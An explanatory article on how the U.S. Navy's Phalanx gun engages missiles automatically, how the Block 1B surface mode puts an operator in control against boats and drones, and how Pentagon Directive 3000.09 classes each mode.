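# Operator control of the Phalanx gun against small boats and drones

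## How Phalanx finds and shoots at a missile by itself

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that warships carry as a last defense against anti-ship missiles. Each mount holds six rotating barrels, two radars and a computer. Once a sailor has loaded the gun and switched it to automatic, it can detect an incoming missile, track it, open fire and cease fire with no further human action. Navies call such weapons close-in weapon systems (CIWS). They provide point defense, meaning they protect only the ship or site they stand on, at short range. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, counted about 900 Phalanx mounts in the navies of 22 nations by February 2007.

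The gun began as a weapon against missiles and fast aircraft. In 1999 the Navy installed the first Block 1B, a new version that can also counter small fast boats, helicopters and drones, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). For these targets it relies on a thermal camera and on an operator who identifies the target and orders fire. Block 1B thus widened the gun's target set, meaning the kinds of object that a navy intends a weapon to engage in a given mode. Whether the wider set undermines navies' reasons for accepting an automatic gun depends partly on how the automatic mode picks its targets and partly on how much of the human control in Block 1B was new.

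### Why the Navy wanted an automatic gun

On 21 October 1967, two small Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said with Soviet-made Styx missiles. Kojukharov (2005), a Bulgarian naval officer, writes that the destroyer's commander feared only submarines and ignored the missile boats on patrol. He counts four missiles, while an illustrated history of Phalanx on NavWeaps gives three and wrongly places the attack during the Six-Day War, which had ended that June.

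Until then, according to the same history, fleets had planned their air defense around aircraft with pilots. A cruise missile was smaller and flew lower, and a country with a minor navy could buy one and fire it from a boat. The U.S. Navy had first tested a short-range missile system to defend against such weapons, later known as Sea Sparrow, in February 1967, eight months before the Eilat sank. The sinking made the search for a defense urgent. Early Sea Sparrows were crude, according to *Phalanx* (2021) on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, so the Navy also ordered a last-ditch gun. To save time, it chose the Vulcan, a rotary cannon already in service.

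The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) dates the proposal for Phalanx to 1968. General Dynamics built it, and a prototype was installed on USS King in 1973. In 1975 the Navy put another on an empty hulk and fired several kinds of missile at it. The gun destroyed all of them before they reached the hulk. In full operational trials on USS Bigelow in 1977, the gun detected small missile-like targets against nearby islands, under heavy radar jamming, and exceeded the Navy's maintenance and reliability requirements. Production began in 1978, and the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea received the first production guns in 1980. The gun did less well in regular service than in the trials. The NavWeaps data page cites a Navy database that put its availability at between 72 and 81 percent for fiscal years 1997 to 1999.

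Phalanx's designers left people out of the firing sequence to make it faster. In *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article from the Navy's weapons center at Dahlgren, Kunstmann (2025) still describes the system's purpose as responding automatically, faster than a human can react.

### One engagement, from detection to the next target

The mount needs little from the ship beyond electric power, cooling water and a compass heading. It can take target information from a larger combat system but does not need it. NavWeaps describes an engagement as follows.

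The upper antenna searches for targets. On the early model it turns 90 times a minute, so it sweeps each bearing every two-thirds of a second. It picks up an incoming object at about 10 nautical miles, and the computer uses successive echoes to build a track, a running estimate of the object's position, course and speed. The computer then checks the track against its threat tests, described below, and ranks the object against any others.

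At about 5 miles the lower antenna takes over. This tracking radar covers a much smaller patch of sky and measures far more precisely. It locks on to the target and steers the gun. At about 2 miles the computer opens fire.

The Exocet, a French-made missile that figures in much of this history, flies at about 600 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. At that speed it covers the last 10 nautical miles in roughly 70 seconds, the last 5 in 35 and the last 2 in 14.

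Sources disagree about the range at which the gun fires. According to the NavWeaps data page, the Block 1 gun ranks its first six threats at about 10,000 yards (5 nautical miles) and engages at 4,000 yards (2 nautical miles). The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* put the gun's reach at about one mile. The National Research Council gives a range of 5 km down to 300 m, with low effectiveness beyond a few kilometers and inside 500 m. An older fact sheet, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, lists the range as "Classified".

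The sources probably disagree partly because some give the range at which the gun opens fire and others the range at which its rounds do reliable damage. NavWeaps puts the second at no more than 1,490 m (0.8 nautical miles) for the standard round. Opening fire earlier makes some sense, since the missile keeps closing while the rounds are in the air, but it uses up ammunition. A later model fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550. If it opened fire at 2 nautical miles and didn't stop, it would use about 600 rounds before an Exocet came within 1,490 m. This slightly favors the shorter figures, but the open sources don't support an estimate much more exact than "between 1 and 2 nautical miles".

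Once the gun is firing, the tracking radar follows both the missile and the outgoing rounds. The computer measures the gap between them and moves the barrels to close it, a process engineers call closed-loop spotting. If the rounds pass to the left of the missile, the computer shifts the aim right by the measured amount.

The NavWeaps history adds that the third round is usually on target. The radar correction is unlikely to explain this, because at 4,500 rounds a minute the third round leaves the barrel less than three hundredths of a second after the first, when the first has traveled only about 30 m. If the claim holds, it must reflect good initial aim. The National Research Council notes that the gun deliberately scatters its shots to make up for pointing errors, so the designers do not seem to have relied on single rounds.

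The Navy's rounds are solid metal with no explosive, so they must hit the missile to damage it. A hit can set off the warhead or damage the airframe so badly that the airflow tears the missile apart. The National Research Council considers only setting off the warhead effective close to the ship, presumably because the wreckage of a broken missile would still be moving fast enough to reach the hull.

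The computer counts the target as destroyed if its echo vanishes from the radar, or if it breaks up with an abrupt change of speed and direction. The computer then turns the gun on the next threat without needing an order, up to six targets in all, or ceases fire and goes back to searching.

### The tests a contact must pass

According to NavWeaps, the computer fires only at a contact that is getting closer to the ship, could maneuver to hit it, and is moving at a speed between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust. The computer uses the contact's heading and speed to work out whether it could hit the ship. The contact need not be heading straight for the ship, since a missile may still turn.

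All of these tests concern a target's motion, so they don't distinguish a friendly jet from a hostile one. A jet that is flying away fails the first test, and one that is crossing too fast and too far away to turn in fails the second.

The gun has no other way to tell whether an aircraft is friendly. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, a system known as identification friend or foe (IFF), but Phalanx does not read the answer. A friendly aircraft that flies toward the ship at a speed within the limits can therefore pass every test that a missile passes, and its crew cannot change the result by radio. To protect the aircraft, either its pilot has to keep clear of the ship or the ship's officers have to keep the gun out of automatic.

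Phalanx can also fire at the wrong object. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi missile approached a group of ships that included the battleship USS Missouri, which fired chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting decoy material. The Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, in an automatic mode, targeted the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the Missouri, about 3 miles away, but injured nobody. NavWeaps attributes this to a malfunction and does not explain how a drifting cloud passed the tests. At the least, the tests are rules for sorting radar echoes, and they work only as well as the radar's tracks.

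### Standby, manual and automatic

The crew can choose whether the computer or the operator decides to fire. In **automatic mode**, the computer selects an air target and opens fire without an operator's order. In **manual air mode**, the computer searches for, tracks and sorts targets in the same way, but when it finds a threat it only displays a recommendation to fire, and the gun does not fire until the operator acts. According to an unnamed official cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*, the gun would not have fired in manual mode but should have sounded alarms.

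Standby comes before either of these. The equipment is on and warming up or waiting, and it will not engage anything. The operator can also use an override to break off an engagement that the computer has begun.

The manual air mode is much older than Block 1B. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a Navy training text on an earlier model, lists automatic and manual as the two ways to operate the gun against air targets. The gun's best-known failure came on 17 May 1987, when an Iraqi fighter hit the American frigate USS Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 of the crew. The ship's Phalanx never fired. Captain Glenn Brindel told reporters three days later that he normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, the Los Angeles Times reported. A 1987 opinion article in the same newspaper defended the manual setting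 as correct under the ship's rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a commander may use force.

Brindel also said that the crew was switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile struck. The Navy's formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released, found instead that the gun was in standby during the entire attack and that nobody had switched it even to manual. The sailor who operated it had left his post some 20 minutes before the first hit. In a chronology from the U.S. Naval Institute (USNI), the crew placed the gun in standby only at 2108, a minute before impact. Naval Gazing (2025) interprets that step as a warm-up. The investigation deserves the most weight because it rests on formal hearings and ship's records, while Brindel was speaking from memory within days of the attack. The accounts do not conflict on the point that a captain could require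 a human decision before the gun fired, twelve years before Block 1B. Brindel described doing so as his normal practice.

The ship's command chooses the mode. According to a training slide for Navy officers, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) keeps online, automatic tracking and engagement are allowed "at command discretion", and operators must take a system out of its safer settings before any weapon can fire. So even the automatic mode starts with a human decision, but that decision covers a period of time and an area of sky, and people make it before they have seen the object that the gun will shoot at.

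### Operator control and supervision

Under **operator control**, a person chooses the target, the machine tracks it and aims, and the weapon fires only when the person orders it to. Under **supervision**, the weapon fires by itself unless the person watching it steps in to stop it.

The National Research Council makes much the same distinction in its notes on ship defenses. It describes the Block 1B camera and tracker as "man-in-the-loop", and the fire control of the Sea Sparrow missile as "manned only to intervene in automatic process". Phalanx fits the second description when it runs in automatic with an operator ready to override it.

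The manual air mode fits neither definition exactly. The computer chooses the target and recommends the engagement, but the gun fires only if the operator orders it to. Operators could therefore already decide whether to fire before Block 1B, which let them pick out the target as well.

The operator's consent also prevents mistakes only if the operator knows what the gun is aimed at. In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a practice target for the ship's gunners. The radar had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target behind it. According to NavWeaps, a review board found that the Phalanx was in manual control and that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before the A-6 was out of the gun's range. Both crew members ejected and survived.

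## What Block 1B added and how an operator uses it

The Navy made its earlier upgrades to Phalanx in response to better missiles. Block 1 let the radar search higher, and Block 1A had a computer that could follow a maneuvering target, according to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, part of the U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), a training course for sailors who run such weapons. Block 1B was the first version with a mode for targets on the water. By then the Navy was preparing to fight near coasts rather than on the open ocean, according to *Defense Acquisitions* (2000), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Small boats, helicopters and light aircraft can reach a warship close to shore, and the gun's radars were poorly suited to all of them.

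### Why slow targets were hard for the radars

The gun's two radars both use motion to separate a target from its background. FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* lists the search radar as a moving-target type, which compares the echoes of successive pulses and cancels those that have not changed. The tracking radar is a pulse-Doppler type, which measures how much a moving object shifts the frequency of its echo.

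For an object closing at speed *v*, the shift is 2*v*/λ, where λ is the radar's wavelength. FAS places both radars in the Ku band, which runs from 12 to 18 gigahertz. At 15 gigahertz the wavelength is 2 cm, so each meter per second of closing speed shifts the echo by 100 hertz. The shift is about 27,000 hertz for an Exocet approaching at 600 miles an hour, 2,600 for a speedboat at 50 knots, and 500 for a boat at 10 knots.

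Waves also move, often at a few meters per second, so their echoes (sea clutter) fill the lowest few hundred hertz of Doppler shift. A filter strict enough to remove these echoes also removes many slow boats, while a looser one lets waves through as false targets. A sea-skimming missile flies just above the same waves, but it moves fast enough that its echo is far from theirs in frequency. The body of a hovering helicopter produces no Doppler shift. Its rotor blades do, but their echo is weak and spread over many frequencies.

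The automatic mode ignores anything below its minimum speed, so it would not have engaged a slow boat even with a steady radar track. The Navy has not published figures on how well the older radars tracked boats, so this explanation is based on how radars of these types generally work.

### What the new parts do

GAO names three additions in Block 1B: a thermal imager, an "automatic acquisition video tracker" and a system that stabilizes the imager. The imager sits on the side of the dome that covers the radars. It forms a picture from heat, so it works by day and night and can show a boat that is not moving. The training text and FAS both mistakenly call it a "Forward-Looking Infrared Radar". Unlike a radar, it does not send out pulses and time their return, so it gives a target's direction but not its distance.

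The computer needs the target's distance to calculate how far ahead of it to aim. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* lists a muzzle velocity of 1,113 m per second for the standard round, so the round takes at least 0.9 seconds to travel 1,000 m. A boat crossing at 50 knots moves about 23 m in that time, so the gun has to aim that far ahead of it. GAO describes a separate Navy camera system from the same period that had a laser range finder, but GAO's list of Block 1B parts doesn't include one. The tracking radar probably supplies the range, since an older U.S. Navy fact file describes the radars and the camera as working together against these targets.

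Stabilization keeps the camera pointed at the same spot while the ship rolls. At 1,000 m, an error of one degree moves the line of sight by 17 m, which is longer than most speedboats. The video tracker is software that follows an object from one frame to the next and steers the camera and gun to stay on it, so the operator does not have to hold a moving boat in the crosshairs by hand.

The camera also helps against missiles. According to GAO, it improves the gun's aim by giving the computer more accurate angles. General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2017), a brochure from the gun's maker, claims a significant improvement in the range at which the gun can engage missiles. The camera can therefore feed an automatic engagement with no person looking at the picture. It lets an operator identify targets, but adding it did not by itself put an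 operator in control.

The new barrels and ammunition also serve both purposes. The original barrels came from an aircraft gun that fired short bursts, and NavWeaps reports that they scattered their shots more widely as they wore out. The replacements are 18 inches longer and much thicker, with a brace and a muzzle restraint to hold them steady. The new round, the Mark 244, has a projectile that weighs 0.33 pounds instead of 0.22. Its designers meant it to pierce missiles. Like the older round, it contains no explosive, so to end an attack by a boat it probably has to hit the engine, the crew or a cargo of explosives. The Mark 244 jammed more often at first because its different center of gravity left it slightly out of place in the feed mechanism, which dented the cartridge case.

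A smaller change lets the Block 1B mount point the gun further down, which matters mainly against boats. According to NavWeaps, the first Phalanx could point 10 degrees below the horizontal, while Block 1B can point 25 degrees below. On a level ship with the gun 15 m above the water, that brings the closest point on the water it can hit from about 85 m away to about 32 m.

Block 1B's main addition for the operator is a picture of the target. Raytheon, which makes Phalanx, says the Block 1B control stations let operators "visually track and identify targets before engagement". Crews could run older versions from a panel near the mount or from a remote panel in the combat information center, the room where a ship's officers follow the battle, but an operator could learn what the radar had found only by asking someone else on the ship.

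### From the first sighting to the burst

The training text calls the new way of operating the gun Phalanx Surface Mode (PSUM). Despite its name, this **surface mode** covers low, slow or hovering aircraft as well as boats. Slow drones also fit that description, so the Navy could add them as targets without a new mode.

The Navy has not published a step-by-step procedure for the surface mode, so the table below reconstructs one from training texts, the Navy's list of tasks for its sailors and the manufacturers' documents. The right-hand column gives the equivalent step in the manual air mode.

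| Step | Surface mode | Manual air mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cue | Person or the ship's command system | Machine |
| Turning the mount | Machine, probably on a person's instruction | Machine |
| Camera search | Person; the software's part is not public | Not required |
| Identification | Person | Machine, by the target's motion |
| Tracking | Machine | Machine |
| Order to fire | Person | Person, after the machine recommends it |
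| Burst | Machine; who ends it is not public | Machine |
| Reassessment | Probably a person | Machine |

An engagement starts with a cue, a report of something to look at, which could come from a lookout or the ship's surface-search radar. The U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman (FC)* (2025), which lists what sailors in this trade must be able to do, assigns tracking and reporting surface contacts to petty officers third class. FAS also describes a version of Phalanx in which the ship's command system controls the gun's sensors and assigns it targets. Neither source describes how a cue for a boat reaches the Phalanx operator.

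The mount then turns toward the contact. At the rates NavWeaps gives for Block 1B, a quarter turn takes about one second. Because the camera is on the mount, a sailor who only wants a closer look at a boat also points the gun in its general direction. One mount cannot aim at a boat and a missile at the same time. The public documents do not explain whether the automatic mode keeps running while an operator uses the camera, or how the gun would switch to a missile if one appeared.

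Next, the operator searches the picture for the target. The software may do some of this, since "automatic acquisition" normally means that a tracker can find and lock on to an object by itself. No public document establishes whether this tracker locks on only after the operator has centered a boat in the picture, or picks out objects and offers them to the operator. The difference would matter most with several boats in view, because the operator might simply accept whichever one the software locked on to first.

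People identify the targets. *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars* (Martin, 2007), a Raytheon presentation about the gun's land version, lists the radar for detecting incoming targets and the camera for "Visual Target ID". Identifying a boat probably involves more people than the operator. Under the Navy's task list, a petty officer third class recommends how to classify a surface contact, and a petty officer first class, two ranks higher, classifies it and sets its priority. In *Attention to the creed*, an article from DVIDS, the U.S. military's news service, a fire controlman lists watch stations on his ship, including a Phalanx operator at the remote station and a separate coordinator for the ship's point defense weapons.

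The task list is weak evidence about the gun, however. It covers every weapon that fire controlmen operate, and it divides the tasks for air contacts almost the same way as those for surface contacts. In automatic mode, Phalanx performs most of those air tasks without a sailor's input. The list therefore shows who on a ship is involved in decisions about a contact, but not how much of the work the gun takes over.

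Once the operator chooses a target, the video tracker follows it and the computer calculates where to aim. A person then orders fire. According to the task list, a petty officer third class engages surface targets and a petty officer first class coordinates the engagement. The list does not specify who may authorize the shot, which depends on the captain's orders and the rules of engagement. It does assign chief petty officers to write "pre-planned responses" to surface threats, so officers and senior sailors may have made part of the decision before anyone sees the boat. In that case, the operator has to judge whether the boat in the picture fits the plan.

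The gun fires more slowly at these targets. The U.S. Navy's 2021 fact file gives a rate of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft and 3,000 against "asymmetric threats", its term for the small boats, helicopters, drones and other aircraft that Block 1B can counter. The Navy does not explain the difference, but the slower rate saves ammunition. A full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts 31 seconds at the lower rate and about 21 seconds at the higher one. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* also gives the 21-second figure. The gun also usually has more time to hit a boat or a hovering helicopter than a missile, so there is less need to fire as many rounds as possible in a second or two.

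FAS lists bursts of 60 or 100 rounds as well as continuous fire. If those settings apply to the surface mode, a burst lasts 1.2 or 2 seconds, and a full magazine holds enough for 15 of the 100-round bursts. NavWeaps mentions the same settings only for the original Block 0, so they may be out of date. It is not public whether the operator has to hold down a trigger or the gun completes a burst after a single press. If the trigger has to stay pressed, the operator could stop a burst partway through after realizing the target was wrong.

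After the burst, someone has to judge whether the boat is still a threat. In the air modes, the computer judges this by checking for a lost echo or an abrupt change of course and speed. Neither test works well for a boat. A boat with a wrecked engine may float where it stopped and still return an echo, and an undamaged boat may turn sharply to dodge. The 2021 fact file mentions automatic kill assessment only for missiles and high-speed aircraft, and the Navy's task list assigns petty officers third class to report the damage after a surface engagement. The operator therefore probably looks at the picture and decides whether to fire again.

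### How this differs from approving the computer's choice

The manual air mode and the surface mode both require a person to order fire. Martin's diagram of an air engagement has six steps: search, assign, track, recommend fire, gun fire and kill assessment. In the manual air mode, the operator acts between the recommendation and the firing. In the surface mode, a person has to act earlier, because the operator or someone else on the ship must choose the target before the gun can track it.

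An operator in the manual air mode may approve a bad recommendation, and in the Yugiri accident the gunnery officer ordered fire while the radar was following the wrong aircraft. An operator in the surface mode may instead pick the wrong boat or overlook the right one. No public document mentions a surface-mode alarm like the "recommend fire" signal that alerts an operator to a missile.

The surface mode leaves more decisions to people, but that does not necessarily make it safer. It suits targets that the computer cannot sort by motion. A fishing boat and a boat full of explosives can follow the same course at the same speed, so in Block 1B a person has to tell them apart by looking at a picture and using whatever else the ship's crew knows about the boat.

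### What the Navy means by "man-in-the-loop"

According to the older Navy fact file, Phalanx "automatically detects, tracks and engages" missiles and aircraft, while Block 1B's "man-in-the-loop system counters the emerging littoral warfare threat". The file lists this littoral, or coastal, threat as small fast boats, "small terrorist aircraft", helicopters and floating mines.

In the 2021 version, the Navy omits the phrase "man-in-the-loop", attributes the new ability to the camera, adds drones to the list of targets, and drops mines and the word "terrorist". It still uses "automatically" only for missiles and high-speed aircraft, so the missing phrase is poor evidence that the Navy now lets the gun fire at boats by itself. The Navy may just have shortened the page. But anyone who cites the Navy's description as a promise of human control is relying on the older version.

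The phrase is also imprecise, since taken literally it would cover the manual air mode too. Martin, writing for potential buyers, lists "Man-in-the-Loop, Autonomous or Integrated Operation" among the benefits of Block 1B without tying any of the three to a type of target. The older fact file is clearer because it links human involvement to particular targets, but neither fact file describes a software lock that would prevent automatic fire at a boat.

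### From one frigate to the whole fleet

The Navy installed the first Block 1B on the frigate USS Underwood in 1999 for evaluation. NavWeaps dates the first operational installation to September 2000, on the frigate USS Taylor. On 12 October 2000, suicide bombers in a small boat attacked the destroyer USS Cole in the port of Aden and killed 17 sailors. The attack made small boats a far more urgent concern for the Navy, but it cannot have prompted Block 1B, which the Navy had already developed and tested.

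According to GAO, the Navy planned in June 2000 to equip Underwood and 11 other frigates with Block 1B by July 2002. It had no plan to put Block 1B on destroyers, the Cole's type. Following a 1992 decision, it was preparing to build new destroyers without any Phalanx and to rely on an improved Sea Sparrow missile instead. Raytheon now lists the gun on every class of U.S. surface warship. Neither source explains the change, though the gun's usefulness against boats may well have contributed to it.

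GAO reports that the United States and Germany agreed in November 1998 to extend another point defense weapon, the Rolling Airframe Missile, to helicopters, aircraft and surface ships. This short-range missile, made for shooting down other missiles, needed only new software for the change. Widening Phalanx's target set was more expensive because the Navy bought a camera, a tracker and new control stations, but this equipment also gave the operator a view of the target.

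The Navy later decided to convert every Phalanx in the fleet and aimed to finish by fiscal year 2015. It put the average cost of converting an older mount at about $4.5 million. A newer digital radar, called Baseline 2, cost a further $931,000 per mount, and the Navy planned to install it fleetwide by fiscal year 2019. The surface mode came as part of a general overhaul of the gun, and the Navy has not published a separate price for it.

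### Test results against boats and drones

The Navy completed its operational evaluation of Block 1B in August 1999, aboard Underwood and an uncrewed ship that it uses for live missile tests. GAO gives the date but no result, although the same report includes results for related programs. The newer version of the Rolling Airframe Missile, for example, hit its target in 23 of 24 development firings. The report is about defense against cruise missiles, so GAO had little reason to include scores against boats even if the Navy had supplied them.

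The most detailed public account of the targets comes from Martin's 2007 Raytheon presentation. It lists a jet ski, boats of 18 and 35 feet, boats capable of 50 and 80 knots, three types of helicopter, several aircraft and simulated mines. Pictures show a drone and a Boghammar, a type of fast patrol boat that Iran has used in the Persian Gulf. The slide's title calls the gun "proven" against threats in both the air and surface modes, but the slide doesn't give ranges or the number of shots or hits.

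The list also mixes different kinds of test. It includes a swimmer, whom the Navy presumably did not fire at, and one label on the slide reads "Track Only Op". Some of the trials therefore probably showed only that the camera and tracker could follow a target. An operator needs reliable tracking to engage a boat, but successful tracking does not show that a burst would stop it. The presentation also came from a company with a product to sell.

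No score for the Block 1B gun against boats, helicopters or drones appears to be public, from the 1999 evaluation or from any later test. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests, covered a variant called SeaRAM in its report for fiscal year 2016. SeaRAM keeps the Phalanx radar but carries missiles in place of the gun, and DOT&E assessed it only against anti-ship missiles. It found too few test data for a meaningful numerical assessment even against those missiles, and further details are classified.

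## Why automatic fire at incoming missiles was accepted

The Navy put Phalanx into service in 1980. The Pentagon didn't issue Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, until November 2012, and updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive helps explain why the Pentagon still accepted automatic guns in 2012, when it had to decide which autonomous weapons deserved special scrutiny, but it can't explain why the Navy adopted one 32 years earlier.

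Phalanx is a common example in the debate about weapons that can fire automatically. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms and conflict, uses it to illustrate short-range air defense. The case for letting the gun fire by itself rests on five conditions drawn from several sources. A missile leaves no time for a person to decide, has nobody aboard, and does not move like anything civilian. The gun defends only a small area, and a supervisor can stop it.

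### The five conditions

The simplest reason is lack of time, which was why the Navy originally wanted an automatic gun. The Pentagon's directive has a similar condition, which covers both "time-critical" and "saturation" attacks. The 2023 glossary defines neither term. In ordinary military usage, a time-critical attack, such as a single fast missile, arrives too fast for a considered response. A saturation attack involves more weapons at once than the defenders can handle one by one, so even slow weapons can qualify if enough of them arrive together.

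The crew has too little time to decide whether to fire at an incoming missile, so a machine has to decide if the ship is to shoot at all. The machine could still decide badly, so the case for automatic fire also depends on what the gun is likely to hit.

A missile has no crew, so destroying it does not in itself kill anybody. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the directive, let supervised weapons select targets for local defense, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". A mistake also does less harm when the target has no crew. Firing at a decoy wastes some ammunition, but firing at a friendly jet may kill its crew.

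The idea that no civilian craft moves like a missile has the weakest support in official texts. The closest source is a report by Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign coalition. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) says that, apart from landmines, militaries first applied autonomous targeting mainly at sea and in the air, which are generally less complex than land. Far from shore, an object that skims the waves toward a warship at 600 miles an hour is almost certainly a missile. Phalanx assesses a contact only by its motion, so it can be trusted to choose targets only where motion is enough to identify them. Motion is less informative near a coast, where there is more civilian traffic.

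The directive requires senior officials to verify, before they approve a new autonomous weapon, that its design and intended use account for "risks to non-targets", which include bystanders. Weapons for local defense are exempt from this senior review. The Pentagon may have assumed that bystanders would be rare around such weapons, or it may have left the matter to ordinary testing and legal review, which are still required.

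The small defended area limits how many bystanders the gun can threaten. NavWeaps calls Phalanx a "last chance, point defense" gun, and it opens fire only at objects that have come within a mile or two, though stray rounds can travel further, as they did when they hit the Missouri. The small area also makes a captain's advance decision more meaningful. The person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic doesn't know what it will shoot at either, but does know roughly where the target will be.

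Finally, someone must be able to stop the gun. The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". Forces News, a British military news outlet, reports that a human will always oversee weapons such as the Royal Navy's Phalanx, and links this to a British government policy that weapons "will always remain under human control".

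This condition is harder to meet when the first one holds, because a person who can't react fast enough to order fire at a missile will also struggle to cancel a mistaken shot at something just as fast. Supervision is more useful over a whole watch than within one engagement. For example, an operator who knows a friendly aircraft is due back can take the gun out of automatic well before it arrives.

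The conditions also compensate for one another. A weak veto matters less when the target carries no people and nothing civilian resembles it, because mistakes should then be rare and seldom fatal. If the gun fired by itself at boats, safety would depend much more on the veto.

### What the Pentagon exempted

Directive 3000.09 sets a general requirement that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and the word "appropriate" can permit an automatic gun. The directive does not define how to measure whether a level of judgment is appropriate.

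Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Under the 2023 text, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Among other things, they check how much room the weapon leaves for human judgment, the limits on its operating time and area, how it is likely to fail and how it will be tested.

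Both versions exempt a class of weapons whose description fits Phalanx so closely that the drafters probably had it and similar ship defenses in mind.

| Term | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapon | "Human-supervised autonomous weapon systems" | "Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems" |
| Targets | "targets, with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "materiel targets" |
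| Purpose | "local defense" | "local defense" |
| Attack | "time-critical or saturation attacks" | "time-critical or saturation attacks" |
| Bases | "Static defense of manned installations" | "Static defense of installations with personnel, including networked defense" |
| Ships and vehicles | "Onboard defense of manned platforms" | "Onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel" |

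The exemption covers only the senior review. The military must still test the weapon, train its operators and have lawyers review it, and the law of war and the rules of engagement still apply when a crew uses it.

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, points out that the revised definition of such a weapon drops the word "human" before "operator". This changes little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so "operator-supervised" still means supervised by a human.

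The addition of networked defense matters more. The 2012 wording required a gun that protected a ship to be on board. The 2023 wording also covers weapons elsewhere that defend the ship through a network, which loosens the idea of a small defended area. Phalanx still fits the older wording because its short range limits it to defending the ship that carries it.

The 2023 directive also added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told the defense news site Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop some armed robots. In 2012 the exemption for local defense applied only where people were on the ship or base under attack, so the Pentagon could justify automatic fire as a way to save their lives. That justification does not apply to an uncrewed vessel, although its loss might still endanger people who depend on it.

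The 2023 wording may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports the same instruction and date. The 90-day deadline fell on 3 September.

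The memorandum is mainly about adopting artificial intelligence faster. It does not mention point defense or prescribe new wording for the exemption, but it does require AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". A system with a supervisor who can override it could meet that definition even if the supervisor chose none of the targets.

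*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of U.S. targeting doctrine. The revision's chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Phalanx has selected and struck targets by itself since 1980, using fixed rules about speed and direction, so the official's assurance holds only if it is limited to AI. If it became normal for humans only to supervise other weapons too, Phalanx would no longer need a special justification, and the five conditions would be much weaker limits.

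### How the directive classes each mode

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Phalanx in automatic mode meets this definition because it can complete an engagement if the operator does nothing. The operator can override the gun, which makes it operator-supervised but still autonomous.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The surface mode fits this definition well because a person chooses the boat, and the directive explicitly permits the machine to acquire and track it.

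Semi-autonomous is the better label for the manual air mode, though this mode is harder to classify because the computer finds the target and recommends fire. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify potential targets and cue them to an operator, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. A recommendation that the operator is free to refuse looks more like a cue than a selection. However, the directive defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", so on a strict reading the computer has already selected the target when it displays its recommendation. The gun cannot fire in this mode without an operator, so it is not autonomous on either reading.

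A semi-autonomous weapon requires less human control than "man-in-the-loop" may suggest. The directive allows such a weapon to control the "timing of when to fire", so an operator could select a boat and let the computer decide when to shoot. The operator may also select a specific group of targets, and the directive's examples include "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels". A general class, such as all fast boats, does not qualify. A version of Phalanx that fired on the boats in a flotilla one after another following a single human decision could therefore count as semi-autonomous, but nothing in the Navy's public descriptions suggests that Block 1B can do this.

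The gun as a whole belongs in the stricter category, autonomous weapons. The 2023 directive requires senior approval for these weapons, "including weapon systems with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation", unless an exemption applies. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode. This rules out the classification described in PBS's *5 weapons that don’t need a human to pull the trigger*, which reports that many weapons count as semi-autonomous even though they "could function by themselves with just the flick of a switch".

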